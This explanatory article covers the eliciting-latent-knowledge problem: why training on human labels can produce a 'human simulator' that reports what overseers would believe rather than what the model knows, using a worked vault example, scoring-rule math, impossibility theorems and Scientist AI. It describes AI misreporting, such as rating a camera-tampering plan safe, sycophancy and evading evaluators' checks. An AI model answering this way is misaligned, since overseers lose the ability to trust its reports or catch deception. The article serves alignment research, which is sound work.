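# Human-simulator answers in question-answering systems trained on human-labeled data

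## What is a human-simulator answer, and how does it differ from a direct one?

Many question-answering systems learn from examples in which a person supplies or approves an answer, and training adjusts the system until its own answers match. The system can match them by answering directly, reporting what its own model of the world implies, or by simulating the human, predicting what the person would say. Both methods give the same answers wherever the person judges correctly, so even good labels may not determine which one the system has learned. The answers differ when people are wrong or uninformed, which is often when a capable system's help would be most useful.

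A *human-simulator answer* is a prediction of what a human would say. The term comes from a research problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit: how to train a prediction system to reveal facts that it relies on but its users cannot see.

### The parts of the system

A *world model* is a probability distribution over what the world is like and how its parts affect one another. Some of its variables can be observed, such as the picture on a camera. A *latent variable* is one that nobody has observed directly, so its value must be inferred. The model's *prior* is the set of probabilities it starts with, and its *posterior* is the set it assigns after updating on the data. When people in this field write that a system "believes" something, they may mean only that the posterior gives it a high probability.

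Whether something is latent depends on the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus but which stayed latent for them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. The observer's skill can matter as much as their access to data. A drone's operator may see every laser range measurement it streams and make nothing of them, while the drone's software infers the shapes of nearby objects. Friedl and colleagues take "latent" in "eliciting latent knowledge" to mean latent for the questioner. The thing may also be latent for the answering system, which may simply be better at guessing it.

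A world model needs a *reporter*, the part of the system that turns a question and the world model's state into an answer in English. A *direct reporter*, which Christiano and colleagues call the "direct translator", gives the answer that the world model represents as true, while a *human simulator* gives the answer that a human labeler would give.

### The vault, with numbers

The 2021 report explains the difference using the example of a vault. An AI system operates a building full of sensors and actuators to protect a diamond, and the owner watches the room through a camera. Some of the system's possible actions are too complicated for the owner to follow, and a few of them would result in the diamond being gone while the camera still showed it.

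Some illustrative numbers make the two answers easier to compare. Before seeing any evidence, the owner and the system both assign a probability of 0.97 that the diamond is in place, 0.01 that a thief has taken it openly, and 0.02 that a thief has taken it and put up a screen that shows the camera a picture of the diamond. The video then shows the diamond. The system also reads a floor sensor that the owner doesn't know about, and the sensor gives a signal that is 50 times as likely if there has been a theft as if there has not.

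| State of the vault | Prior | After the video | After the video and the floor sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Open theft | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft behind a fake screen | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

The video rules out open theft and leaves the other two possibilities in their old proportion, so the owner's probability for "present" is 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98. The floor signal then multiplies the weight of the remaining theft by 50, from 0.02 to 1.00. The weight of "present" stays at 0.97, so its probability falls to 0.97 / 1.97, or about 0.49. When asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct reporter returns 0.49 and the human simulator returns 0.98. If the owner wants a yes or no, the direct reporter gives a hesitant no and the human simulator gives a confident yes, although both use the same world model.

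An appendix to the 2021 report has a version of the two reporters that returns probabilities, for a toy universe built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules. It carries over to the vault. Let *w* stand for one complete way the world could be, *P(w)* for the system's posterior, obs(*w*) for what the person would see if *w* were the case, and *P_H* for the person's own probabilities. For a question *q*:

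$$\text{direct}(q)=\sum_w P(w)\cdot[\,q \text{ is true in } w\,]$$

$$\text{simulator}(q)=\sum_w P(w)\cdot P_H(q \mid \text{obs}(w))$$

The direct reporter adds up the probability of all the worlds in which the diamond is there. The human simulator goes through the same worlds, works out what the person would see in each, and averages what the person would conclude. In the vault example, the video leaves only two kinds of world possible, and the owner sees the same picture in both. *P_H* is therefore 0.98 in both, so the average is also 0.98, however the system divides its probability between them. The floor sensor doesn't change this answer, which would still be 0.98 even if the system became certain of the theft.

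Simulating a person is harmless when the person's view includes everything relevant. Both formulas give 0.97 before the video and the sensor signal come in, and both give 0 if the camera shows an empty pedestal. Problems arise when the system has evidence that the person lacks, or when both have evidence that only the system can interpret.

If someone asks the direct reporter "What does the owner believe about the diamond?", it should return 0.98. The human simulator gives that same answer when the question is about the diamond itself.

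### Honest and truthful

An answer is *honest* if it reports what the system believes and *truthful* if it reports what is true. Friedl and colleagues define both notions formally, show that they can differ, and prove conditions under which they coincide. In the vault example, suppose a passing truck set off the floor sensor and the diamond is still in place. The direct reporter's 0.49 is still the honest answer, though the human simulator's 0.98 happens to be closer to the truth. But if the world model is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 49 percent chance happen about 49 percent of the time, the diamond will be gone on about 51 of every 100 nights with this evidence, and the human simulator will be confidently wrong on each of them.

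Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a system to honestly report its best judgment. The quality of that judgment depends on the system's world model.

### How the idea took shape

The worry predates its current name. Christiano and colleagues credit "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, with essentially the same counterexample. They also note that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have long been interested in the wider problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones.

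In 2021, Paul Christiano wrote a series of posts on getting models to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers. One of them, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano 2021), describes training an AI jointly to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about what is going on, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 into an account. The training answers cover only questions that people can answer reliably. Christiano calls this the naive training strategy. It is meant to teach the system the "intended policy" of translating what it knows into language, but the system may instead learn an "instrumental policy" of giving whatever answers score well in training. Predicting human answers is the clearest example of an instrumental policy. Christiano's impression was that many machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about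 AI safety were counting on the system to learn the intended policy, while many alignment researchers were very skeptical of the whole project. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up post that grew out of joint work with Christiano, lists numerous problems with his first proposed remedy and fixes some of them.

Christiano was at first mainly concerned that a system that already models people, because its task requires it, would reuse that model to answer questions. Later in the series he added a case in which copying human inference might be simpler than honest translation, even for a system with no other need to model people. The December 2021 report builds on that case. The human simulator it describes can carry out human-style inference by itself, even if the world the system is predicting contains no people. Christiano and colleagues considered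 this the simpler and more general way to state the problem.

Christiano's posts had also begun to describe the AI and the human in the same formal terms, each with its own world model. In the report, each world model is a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depends on which, together with the probability of each variable given the ones that point to it. The two nets can have different variables. A person's net may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the AI's net has a variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator computes the person's variable from the AI's variables, in this case by searching the points for the diamond. The human simulator carries over only the video and the record of the system's actions, and infers the rest as the person would. In the report's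 wording, the direct translator fills in what the human "should believe", while the human simulator fills in what the human "would believe".

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses Bayes nets as a test case, without claiming that real neural networks are Bayes nets. The paper seeks a training method that works in the worst case, so failing on such a simple system is enough to rule a method out. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists.

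The "human" in "human simulator" can be much more capable than an unaided person watching a video. The same report also uses the term for a reporter that simulates labelers who get help from other AI systems, since it will still miss whatever those labelers can't understand even with that help.

The other qualification is that direct translation has no general definition. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concedes that it cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why one should expect them to exist. Suppose an AI that knows about viruses works for people who blame the flu on miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma in the room. Intuitively, the answer should be yes if the guests infected one another and no if somebody poisoned them, but the person's concept is too poor to make either answer clearly right. The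 report therefore limits itself to "narrow" questions about concrete things that people already understand, like a diamond in a room, because one can usually tell what the direct answer to those would be.

### Why the question returns for Scientist AI

*Scientist AI* is a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with no goals of its own, meant to explain the world from observations rather than to imitate or please people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal account, in which a predictor approximates a Bayesian posterior over true-or-false statements in ordinary language. This sounds like a direct reporter by design, because if asked for the probability that the diamond is in the vault,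 the predictor would give the posterior. But much of what it learns from is text that people wrote. Although the proposal treats most of this text as records that somebody said something, the statement "the diamond is in the vault" must still get its meaning from the data. The variable with this label might track what people would say about the diamond rather than the diamond itself, and then even an excellent posterior would yield human-simulator answers. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and require the broader pattern of evidence, not the wording alone, to anchor the variable's meaning. Friedl and colleagues (2026) write that their own largely negative results also apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI.

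### Neither a lie nor an honest mistake

A lie, in the ordinary sense, requires a speaker who believes one thing and asserts another in order to mislead. A human simulator needs no such purpose. Its formula does not include the answer's effect on the listener, and it returns 0.98 whether or not anyone gains from the owner's false confidence. Christiano makes a similar point in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. The instrumental policy is closely related to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so as to gain influence later, but one can state the problem without assuming such a scheme. Bengio and colleagues count an answer as honest only if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". A human simulator can be non-strategic, but it fails this standard because the probability it reports is not the posterior for the thing asked.

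A human-simulator answer can be as harmful as a lie. If the vault system chooses its actions by how safe the diamond will be according to the reporter, a human simulator gives the highest rating to any plan that fools the owner, including a plan to tamper with the camera.

An honest mistake is an error in the system's belief that the reporter passes on faithfully. Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow that the posterior can be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or a model that cannot represent the truth, and that limits on computing power add further errors. Suppose the thief puts up the fake screen and also steps around the floor sensor. The system then has no sign of a theft, and both reporters will wrongly tell the owner that the diamond is almost certainly there. Christiano and colleagues would not count this against the reporter, because their definition of failure requires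 the system to understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and know that it is wrong. A second floor sensor might well have corrected the honest mistake, but it would not correct a human simulator's answer if the owner cannot see its readings either.

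## Why can correct human labels fail to select the direct reporter?

In training on labels, a formula turns the gap between the system's answer and the label into a penalty, and training adjusts the system to make the penalty smaller. Even the formulas that statisticians have known for decades to reward honest probabilities don't solve the problem, because they reward the system for honestly reporting what it believes the label will be, which can differ from what it believes about the world.

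### What a scoring rule rewards

A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is in. Write *S(P, y)* for the penalty on the forecast *P* when the outcome is *y*, and *S(P, Q)* for the average penalty on *P* when outcomes follow the distribution *Q*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule *proper* if

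$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when *P* and *Q* are the same. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes *Q* expects the lowest penalty from announcing *Q*. Any exaggeration or hedging makes the expected penalty worse.

The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Both are strictly proper, but the plain distance between *p* and *y* is not. If a forecaster thinks rain has a probability of 0.7, announcing 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42 under the plain distance, while announcing certain rain gives only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier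 score, the average penalties are 0.21 and 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the purpose of such rules is to encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

In weather forecasting the outcome is a plain fact: it rained or it didn't. To see what happens with human labels, one needs the version of the theory in which forecasts depend on an input *X*. As Waghmare and Ziegel show, a strictly proper rule reaches its lowest average penalty only when the forecast for each input is the distribution of the scored variable *Y* given that input. For a system that learns from labels, *X* is the question plus all the evidence the system has, and *Y* is the label. The best-scoring answer is therefore

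$$P(\text{labeler writes “yes”}\mid \text{question, evidence})$$

and not the probability that "yes" is true. The two are equal if the labels follow the facts.

On the night of the fake screen in the vault example, the system assigned a probability of 0.49 to the diamond being present. The owner, who saw a diamond on the video, would label it "present". Against that label, an answer of 0.49 gets a Brier penalty of 0.26, while the human simulator's answer of 0.98 gets 0.0004. Another strictly proper scoring rule would give different penalties, but it would still score answers against the owner's label rather than the diamond's actual presence.

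### Ten thousand labels

How much this matters depends on the labels. Suppose people label 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and each reporter always assigns 99 percent probability to the answer it favors. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, when that answer matches the label, and −ln 0.01, or about 4.61 nats, when it doesn't. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The penalty for a mismatch is therefore larger by ln 99, or about 4.6 nats.

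| The labels | Direct reporter's loss | Human simulator's loss | Simulator's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100.5 nats | 100.5 nats | none |
| 100 wrong in a predictable way | 560.0 nats | 100.5 nats | 459.5 nats (663 bits) |
| 1 percent flipped at random | about 560 nats | about 560 nats | none on average |

When the labels are correct, the direct reporter and the human simulator give the same 10,000 answers, so no function of the answers and labels can distinguish them. If training selects the direct reporter, something other than the labels must be responsible.

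The predictable errors might be 100 nights on which a thief used a fake screen and the owner wrote "present". The direct reporter gives the true answer on those nights and takes the larger penalty, while the human simulator predicts the owner's mistake and takes the smaller one. The gap of 459.5 nats means that the labels are 99¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10²⁰⁰, times as probable under the simulator. Even someone who initially thought the direct reporter was a trillion trillion times likelier would end up choosing the simulator. A training method with a built-in preference, such as one for simpler programs, would have to favor the direct reporter by more than 663 bits to make up for one percent of the labels being wrong.

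The gap grows with the reporters' confidence. The same 100 errors produce a gap of 220 nats at 90 percent confidence and 691 nats at 99.9 percent. The simulator scores better in both cases, and the Brier score also favors it, by 98 points in total.

A system can fit predictable errors in the labels without simulating the owner on every question. A hybrid that copied the owner on fake-screen nights and answered directly otherwise would also have a loss of 100.5 nats. The labels only determine what the system should answer on questions like those in training.

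Random flips are different because neither reporter can predict them. If a clerk enters one label in a hundred wrongly, for reasons unrelated to the question, each reporter will have 100 mismatches on average. The right confidence in such labels is 99 percent, so no reporter that can't predict the errors can have an expected total loss below 560 nats.

The tie depends on that 99 percent figure. A direct reporter that was nearly certain of the facts and answered at 99.99 percent would lose about 922 nats. Random noise therefore pushes answers away from the extremes, but not toward any human misconception. A direct reporter that allowed for the clerk's slips would fit the labels as well as anything else could. The distortion is also reversible. If the system gives "yes" a probability of *q*, it gives the label "yes" a probability of 0.99*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*), so anyone who knows the error rate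 can solve for *q*. Nobody can similarly recover the system's belief about the diamond from its prediction of the owner's label, because that prediction is the same whatever the system believes about the theft.

Real mistakes fall somewhere between the clerk's slips and the owner's blind spot, and which ones a system learns depends partly on the system. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks fit simple functions first. They conjecture that a pretrained model that represents the intended concept well may smooth over scattered errors. Experiments in which weak teachers train strong students seem to support this. They expect the opposite when a simple but unwanted rule explains many labels. Their example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, which is easy to learn and lowers the loss on many examples if raters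 like agreement.

### A formal version

Friedl and colleagues prove general results that correspond to the rows for correct labels and predictable errors. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with special roles for some variables. Decision variables represent the system's choices, utility variables represent the training reward, and the remaining variables describe the environment. Arrows into a decision variable show what information the system has when it decides.

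One of their examples is a system that judges whether computer code is correct. Let *Y* be whether the code is correct, *D* the system's answer and *E* a human engineer's verdict. The reward *U* is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise. There is no arrow from *Y* to *U*, so the truth can affect the reward only through the engineer. The engineer can tell whether ordinary code is correct. Adversarial code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, so *Y* is latent for the engineer, who has to guess.

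A *policy* is a rule for choosing answers from the available information. In this formalism, an *agent* is a mapping that assigns a policy to each distribution of situations. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy for each distribution in the set earns the highest possible expected reward there.

The formalism keeps two models apart: the true model of the environment, *M\**, and the system's own model of it, *Mᴬ*. An answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if it is the system's best guess, which means that for every alternative value *ŷ*,

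$$\Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=y\mid \text{information})\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid \text{information})$$

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with two football referees who must rule on offside. One relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time, and when they are wrong, he makes an honest but false call because he lacks information. The other has perfect linesmen but believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. His call is also honest but false, even though he had all the information he needed, because he has a bad model of the world.

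Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both kinds of mistake. If the evidence settles the value of *Y* and the system is capable enough, its best guesses about *Y* are always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jon Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's co-authors. Let δ be the most expected reward the system loses, relative to the best policy, under any of a wide range of shifts in its environment. Richens and Everitt showed that the probabilities in the system's model then have errors of at most order δ. The probability of *Y* given the evidence is calculated from a fixed number of these probabilities by multiplying, adding and dividing, so its error is also at most of order δ. Because the evidence settles the value of *Y*, the true probability of the right answer is 1. Once δ is small enough, the system must give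 that answer a probability above one half, which makes it the best guess.

The condition on the evidence is hard to meet. It fails in the vault, where the video and the floor sensor leave a 0.49 probability that the diamond is there, and more skill would not change that. A weaker result holds without it. If the reward depends on the truth, the best guess maximizes expected reward even though it may be wrong. For example, a referee who knows his linesmen are right 99 percent of the time, and whose bonus depends on an infallible video review, should follow the linesmen every time. This is the best-guess counterpart of a proper scoring rule, and it also requires an outcome that matches the facts.

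### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Engineers can make mistakes when they judge code. Friedl and colleagues use the term *evaluation simulator* for a system that answers with whatever the evaluator would believe. This is a broader name for the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some question in training, a well-informed system's best guess about the truth would differ from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict, given the same evidence. Suppose the engineer regularly passes code with a certain kind of memory fault. When a snippet contains that fault, the best guess about the code is "faulty" and the best guess about the engineer's verdict is "correct".

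By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. The reward is highest when the answer matches the evaluator's verdict, so an optimal policy must answer "correct" for the snippet with the memory fault. By the result of Richens and Everitt, a system this capable has an accurate model, so it gives this answer even though its own model makes "faulty" more probable. This is the same case as the row with 100 predictable errors, except that the theorem considers only agents with the maximum reward, so there is no competing preference for the 460 nats to overcome.

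In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training and errs only on some distribution outside it, as the engineer does on adversarial code. If the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, it may still output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues prove this with two reward functions, one that rewards the most probable truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. On the training distributions, the same policies maximize both. An agent that maximizes agreement everywhere therefore gets the highest possible training reward under either function, so the training strategy has no basis for rejecting it. On the adversarial code, the two functions reward different answers, and this agent passes every fault that the engineer would pass.

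The theorem about learnable mistakes shows that the bad outcome is certain for any system that maximizes the reward. Theorem 5.2 shows only that the outcome is possible when the labels are perfect, and it gives no probability. Its conclusion is also arguably close to its premise. If training may produce any fully capable agent, and the simulator is one, then training may produce the simulator. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the simulator is one of these agents, however many correct labels the developers collect.

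### How much rests on the assumptions

Some of the assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, which strengthens a negative result. The system and its developers share one set of variables, and every question points unambiguously to one of them, unlike the partygoers' questions about miasma. The formalism also gives the evaluator a correct model of the world, so that the evaluator errs only for lack of information. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic. Real engineers have false beliefs about code as well as limited time to read it. If training can go wrong even with a shared vocabulary and an evaluator who reasons perfectly, a messier setting is unlikely to fix the problem. The positive result, Theorem 4.1, depends more on these assumptions, because without shared variables it is not clear what an honest answer would be, let alone whether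 a capable system would give one.

Theorem 5.1 also assumes, following Richens and Everitt, that the system's answer doesn't change the parts of the environment on which the reward depends. A vault system whose answers steer its own actuators could violate this assumption. Theorem 5.2 doesn't require it.

Because this definition of honesty uses best guesses instead of probabilities, an honest answer can leave out a large chance of theft. Suppose that in the vault a theft made the floor signal only 40 times as likely, rather than 50. There would then be a 55 percent chance that the diamond was present, so the honest best guess would be "present", the same as the owner's. Most owners, though, would want to hear about the 45 percent chance of theft. Friedl and colleagues chose best guesses partly because language models usually assert things outright.

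The same choice makes learnable mistakes rarer. If the engineer misses a certain fault 40 percent of the time, the most probable verdict on a snippet with that fault is still "faulty", so a direct reporter and an evaluation simulator agree. They disagree under a proper scoring rule, because a system certain of the fault would minimize its expected penalty by answering 0.6, the probability that the engineer labels the snippet "faulty". Asking for probabilities gives more detail about what the system believes, but if the scores come from human labels, it also lets less frequent human errors affect the answers. The argument for Theorem 5.2 still holds for probabilities, because when the labels are correct, the probability of the label equals the probability of the fact throughout training.

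Friedl and colleagues see a deeper difference between their problem and the one that scoring rules solve. Scoring rules and auctions take a person's aims as given and make honesty the best way to achieve them. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for instance, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this incentive depends on the auctioneer handing over the object afterward. A question-answering system gets no reward or penalty for answers it gives after training, so training has to produce a system that keeps answering honestly without either.

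Most possible solutions would work by violating Theorem 5.2's condition of indifference. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, *for all the developers know*, it may output either one. Actual training starts from a particular network, often one with extensive pretraining, and changes it in small steps that reach some of the systems that fit the data more readily than others. If developers could show that this process favored direct reporters, the theorem would no longer apply, even if the training itself had not changed. They could also create a preference deliberately, for example by penalizing complicated or slow reporters or by basing part of the reward on the system's internal workings. The theorem does not establish whether any such preference would favor direct reporters, and a preference for evaluation simulators would also violate indifference.

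Friedl and colleagues remark that their results also cover Scientist AI, which seems right under their definitions. An "agent" in their sense needs no goals or plans, only answers that score as well as possible, and a disinterested predictor trained on an engineer's verdicts would learn the engineer's predictable errors too. But the theorems concern a reward for matching an evaluator, and Scientist AI has a different training target. Bengio and colleagues separate the record that someone made a claim, which they call a communication act, from a latent variable for whether the claim is true. The system could then correctly predict a mistaken assertion without treating it as true. The probability of the claim itself would follow from the prior and the data, so training would favor one of two reporters even if they predicted the assertions equally well. Bengio and colleagues claim that this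 arrangement favors factual explanation over imitation. The one-sentence remark doesn't address that claim, so it doesn't refute it, but it does apply to any human judgment that enters the training data as an established fact.

### What better-informed labelers change

If the problem comes from labelers' ignorance and mistakes, an obvious remedy is better labels. We can remove errors from existing labels or find labelers who can judge harder questions, and these two approaches have different effects.

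Christiano and colleagues discuss several ways to deal with labeling errors. Developers can make the loss more forgiving, penalizing an answer only if a person finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative. They can train an AI critic to point out how a labeler might be mistaken, and let the labeler abstain when in doubt. They can also search for the most damaging errors. If they have some disagreement cases outside the training set, they can estimate which training examples most affect the system's answers there, then discard those examples or have people relabel them more carefully. The fewer examples a system needs to learn from, the higher the error rate it can tolerate. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 may do no harm, but if it takes a billion examples, the rate would need to be something like one in a billion.

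Christiano and colleagues were fairly optimistic about this part of the problem. But removing errors can at best turn the row with 100 predictable errors into the row where all labels are correct. The simulator then loses its 460-nat advantage, and the two reporters are tied. Even perfect re-checking leaves the choice between them open unless some other feature of training favors the direct reporter, in which case a small number of leftover errors may not matter.

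Expert labelers can give correct labels on questions that used to be disagreement cases. Suppose a security specialist replaces the engineer and correctly labels 100 snippets whose faults the engineer would have missed. A simulator of the engineer gets those 100 wrong and scores about 460 nats worse than the direct reporter, so training selects against it. A simulator of the specialist gets them all right and ties with the direct reporter at 100.5 nats. The remaining disagreement cases are the questions that fool the specialist. There are probably fewer of these, but the specialist can't supply the labels on them that would separate the specialist's simulator from the direct reporter.

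The 2021 report follows this pattern through increasingly capable labelers. In one strategy, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive an observer, and then labels the results. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 90 and 17 and concludes that all is well. The operator's label exposes a reporter that copies the observer. It doesn't expose one that uses human concepts but checks all hundred weaknesses each time, more thoroughly than any single person. That reporter would have a perfect record in training but fail when the vault system found an attack that relied on physics no human understood, such as a way to corrupt computer memory under conditions that look innocuous.

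AI assistants could extend human understanding to cover that physics. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that such assistants are honest and do science as well as their resources allow. But gradient descent, which trains a neural network through small adjustments, may find useful patterns with far fewer resources than any process that has to explain them to people. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, which might take far fewer resources to train than a system that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. With any realistic amount of resources, the vault system could then have learned things that its assisted labelers did not know, and a simulator of the assisted labelers would fit every label they produced.

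Christiano and colleagues also consider a speculative method called *imitative generalization*, which searches directly for the change in human beliefs that would let people make the best predictions. In principle, this could close the gap between the labelers' knowledge and the system's. But the best-predicting model might have no variable for "diamond", only unfamiliar quantities that nobody could use to tell whether the diamond was in the vault. The labelers would then predict what the camera shows very well but still not know how to label the question.

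These counterexamples assume the worst case and don't show how often better labelers would fail in practice. If the specialist misses only one fault in a thousand, a simulator of the specialist may work well for checking ordinary software. It is much less reassuring if another AI system is searching for code that will pass the check, because that search will tend to find the faults the specialist misses. Labels that come from a measurement or a later outcome would need separate treatment, since they don't depend on what anyone understands.

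A system's skill at predicting evaluators might even be useful. Harris and colleagues attach to each training example a description of the evaluator that gave the feedback, and after training they ask for the answer that a better evaluator would approve. If that evaluator never erred, simulating it would be the same as telling the truth.

In one small test, a language model with about seven billion parameters judged whether a user had solved a one-digit addition problem correctly. Catching a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was described as being. The researchers then asked for the judgment of an evaluator with no suggestibility, a description that had not occurred in training. The rate of false agreement averaged 21.6 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without the descriptions.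 In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to follow the description, but in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

In another test, a model was trained only on politically slanted articles, each with a correct description of its slant, and then asked to write unbiased ones. An automated grader rated 64.8 percent of its articles even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent when the training articles had no descriptions. For the original model, before any training on slanted articles, the figure was 82.0 percent.

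The model in the addition test had presumably learned in pretraining what a correct sum is, and people can check every answer. In a true disagreement case, the system would have to extrapolate from descriptions of fallible evaluators to an evaluator better than any of them. It might instead arrive at a very careful human who still relies on the camera.

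## Does an explicit Bayesian world model remove the problem?

A system that computes its answers from an explicit posterior, as Scientist AI would, still needs a way to connect the words of a question to a variable in its model, and that variable has to represent the thing asked about. Bengio and colleagues warned in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI that even unbiased, carefully calibrated inference does not rule out deception and bias. If a system predicts only what its data record directly, and the data are mostly text, it will mostly predict what people say.

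### Three ways to connect a question to the model

Suppose engineers draw the vault's Bayes net by hand, with nodes for the thief, the fake screen, the camera picture and the diamond. Anyone can read this model, and the engineers answer questions about the diamond from the node named "diamond present". Renaming that node "owner would say present" would not change any probability in the net. What the node stands for depends on its links to other nodes and on the data behind its probabilities. If those data come from a log in which the owner typed "present" or "missing" each morning, the node models the owner's entries, and the engineers have built a human simulator.

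A node's name doesn't guarantee what the node represents, but a readable model makes it possible to check. One check uses an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the model's other mechanisms unchanged. An engineer could set the camera picture to "diamond" and see what else changes. A node for the diamond itself shouldn't change, because pictures don't cause diamonds, but a node for the owner's log entry should. The larger limitation is that the net contains only what its builders thought of. If they didn't know about the floor sensor, the net would answer 0.98, and the owner would lose the diamond even though the answer was an honest mistake.

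A second design avoids that limit by letting a network learn its own internal state from the camera and sensor streams. Nobody can read this state, so the developers train a reporter on human labels to translate it. The original problem then returns in full, and the impossibility theorems still apply. A better posterior doesn't help, because the direct reporter and the human simulator both use it.

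Scientist AI instead names its variables with sentences. A user who asks "is the diamond in the vault?" then queries the variable with that name directly, so no separate reporter has to learn a translation from labels. Human errors can still enter through the records that the designers treat as facts, and through the meaning of the sentence, which the system has to learn from data produced largely by people.

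| Design | How a question reaches the model | Where a human can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that people define | Someone picks the node with the right name | The data and links behind the node, and whatever its builders left out |
| Learned state with a trained reporter | The reporter translates the state | Every label that trains the reporter |
| Variables named by sentences | The question names the variable | Claims recorded as facts, and the learned meaning of the sentence |

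### Two questions for one distribution

A single world model can hold both the diamond and the owner's opinion of it. Take the night of the fake screen again, and suppose that on nights with this evidence the owner says "present" 98 percent of the time, whether or not the diamond is there, because the owner sees only the video. The system's joint distribution is then:

| | Owner says "present" | Owner says "missing" | Total |
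|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Diamond missing | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Total | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The total of the top row is the probability that the diamond is there, and the total of the left column is the probability that the owner would say so. Nothing in probability theory makes the system confuse the two, and it can even use the owner's answer as evidence about the diamond. If the owner says "present", the probability that the diamond is there is 0.48 / 0.98, which is still about 0.49. The owner's statement adds no information because it is based on a video that the system has already taken into account.

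Now suppose that the developers enter the owner's statement as an observation of the diamond. The system must then set the bottom row to zero, and its probability for "present" goes from 0.49 to 1. This is because, in the Scientist AI formalism that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2026, every record in the dataset is a statement observed to be true, and the posterior conditions on all of them with certainty. If developers do this on many nights, the error also affects nights without a label. The variable called "diamond present" now takes all its recorded values from the owner, so the best prediction for it on a similar night is 0.98, the total of the left column. The model now treats the two questions as one, and it may have no variable left for the diamond itself.

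More computing power would not separate them again. Bengio and colleagues define a failure of *epistemic caution* as a query on which the predictor's probability is high but the posterior it should approximate is not. At one setting, for example, an answer above 0.95 is a failure if the posterior is below 0.90. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training if the predictor converges to the posterior. In the vault example, an answer of 0.98 would count as a failure if the posterior were 0.49. But if mislabeled records have moved the posterior itself to 0.98, the same answer matches it exactly and does not count as a failure.

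### What averaging over reporters changes

Ordinary training produces one set of network weights, and so one way of answering. In his 2024 blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio objects that many hypotheses may fit the data equally well, and that the usual training objective does not make a system keep track of the ones it did not pick. Even unlimited observational data can be consistent with several causal models. A Bayesian learner would keep them all and assign each a probability.

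The direct reporter and the human simulator are two such hypotheses about what the variable "diamond present" tracks. If the learner gives each a weight of one half, its answer on the night of the fake screen is

$$0.5\times 0.49+0.5\times 0.98\approx 0.74$$

The weights in this example are made up, but it shows a real advantage, which is that ambiguity in the labels becomes visible as uncertainty about the answer. An owner who sends for a guard whenever the probability drops below 0.9 would not send for one at the human simulator's 0.98, but would at 0.74. A more cautious rule would take the lower of the two values, 0.49, instead of combining them.

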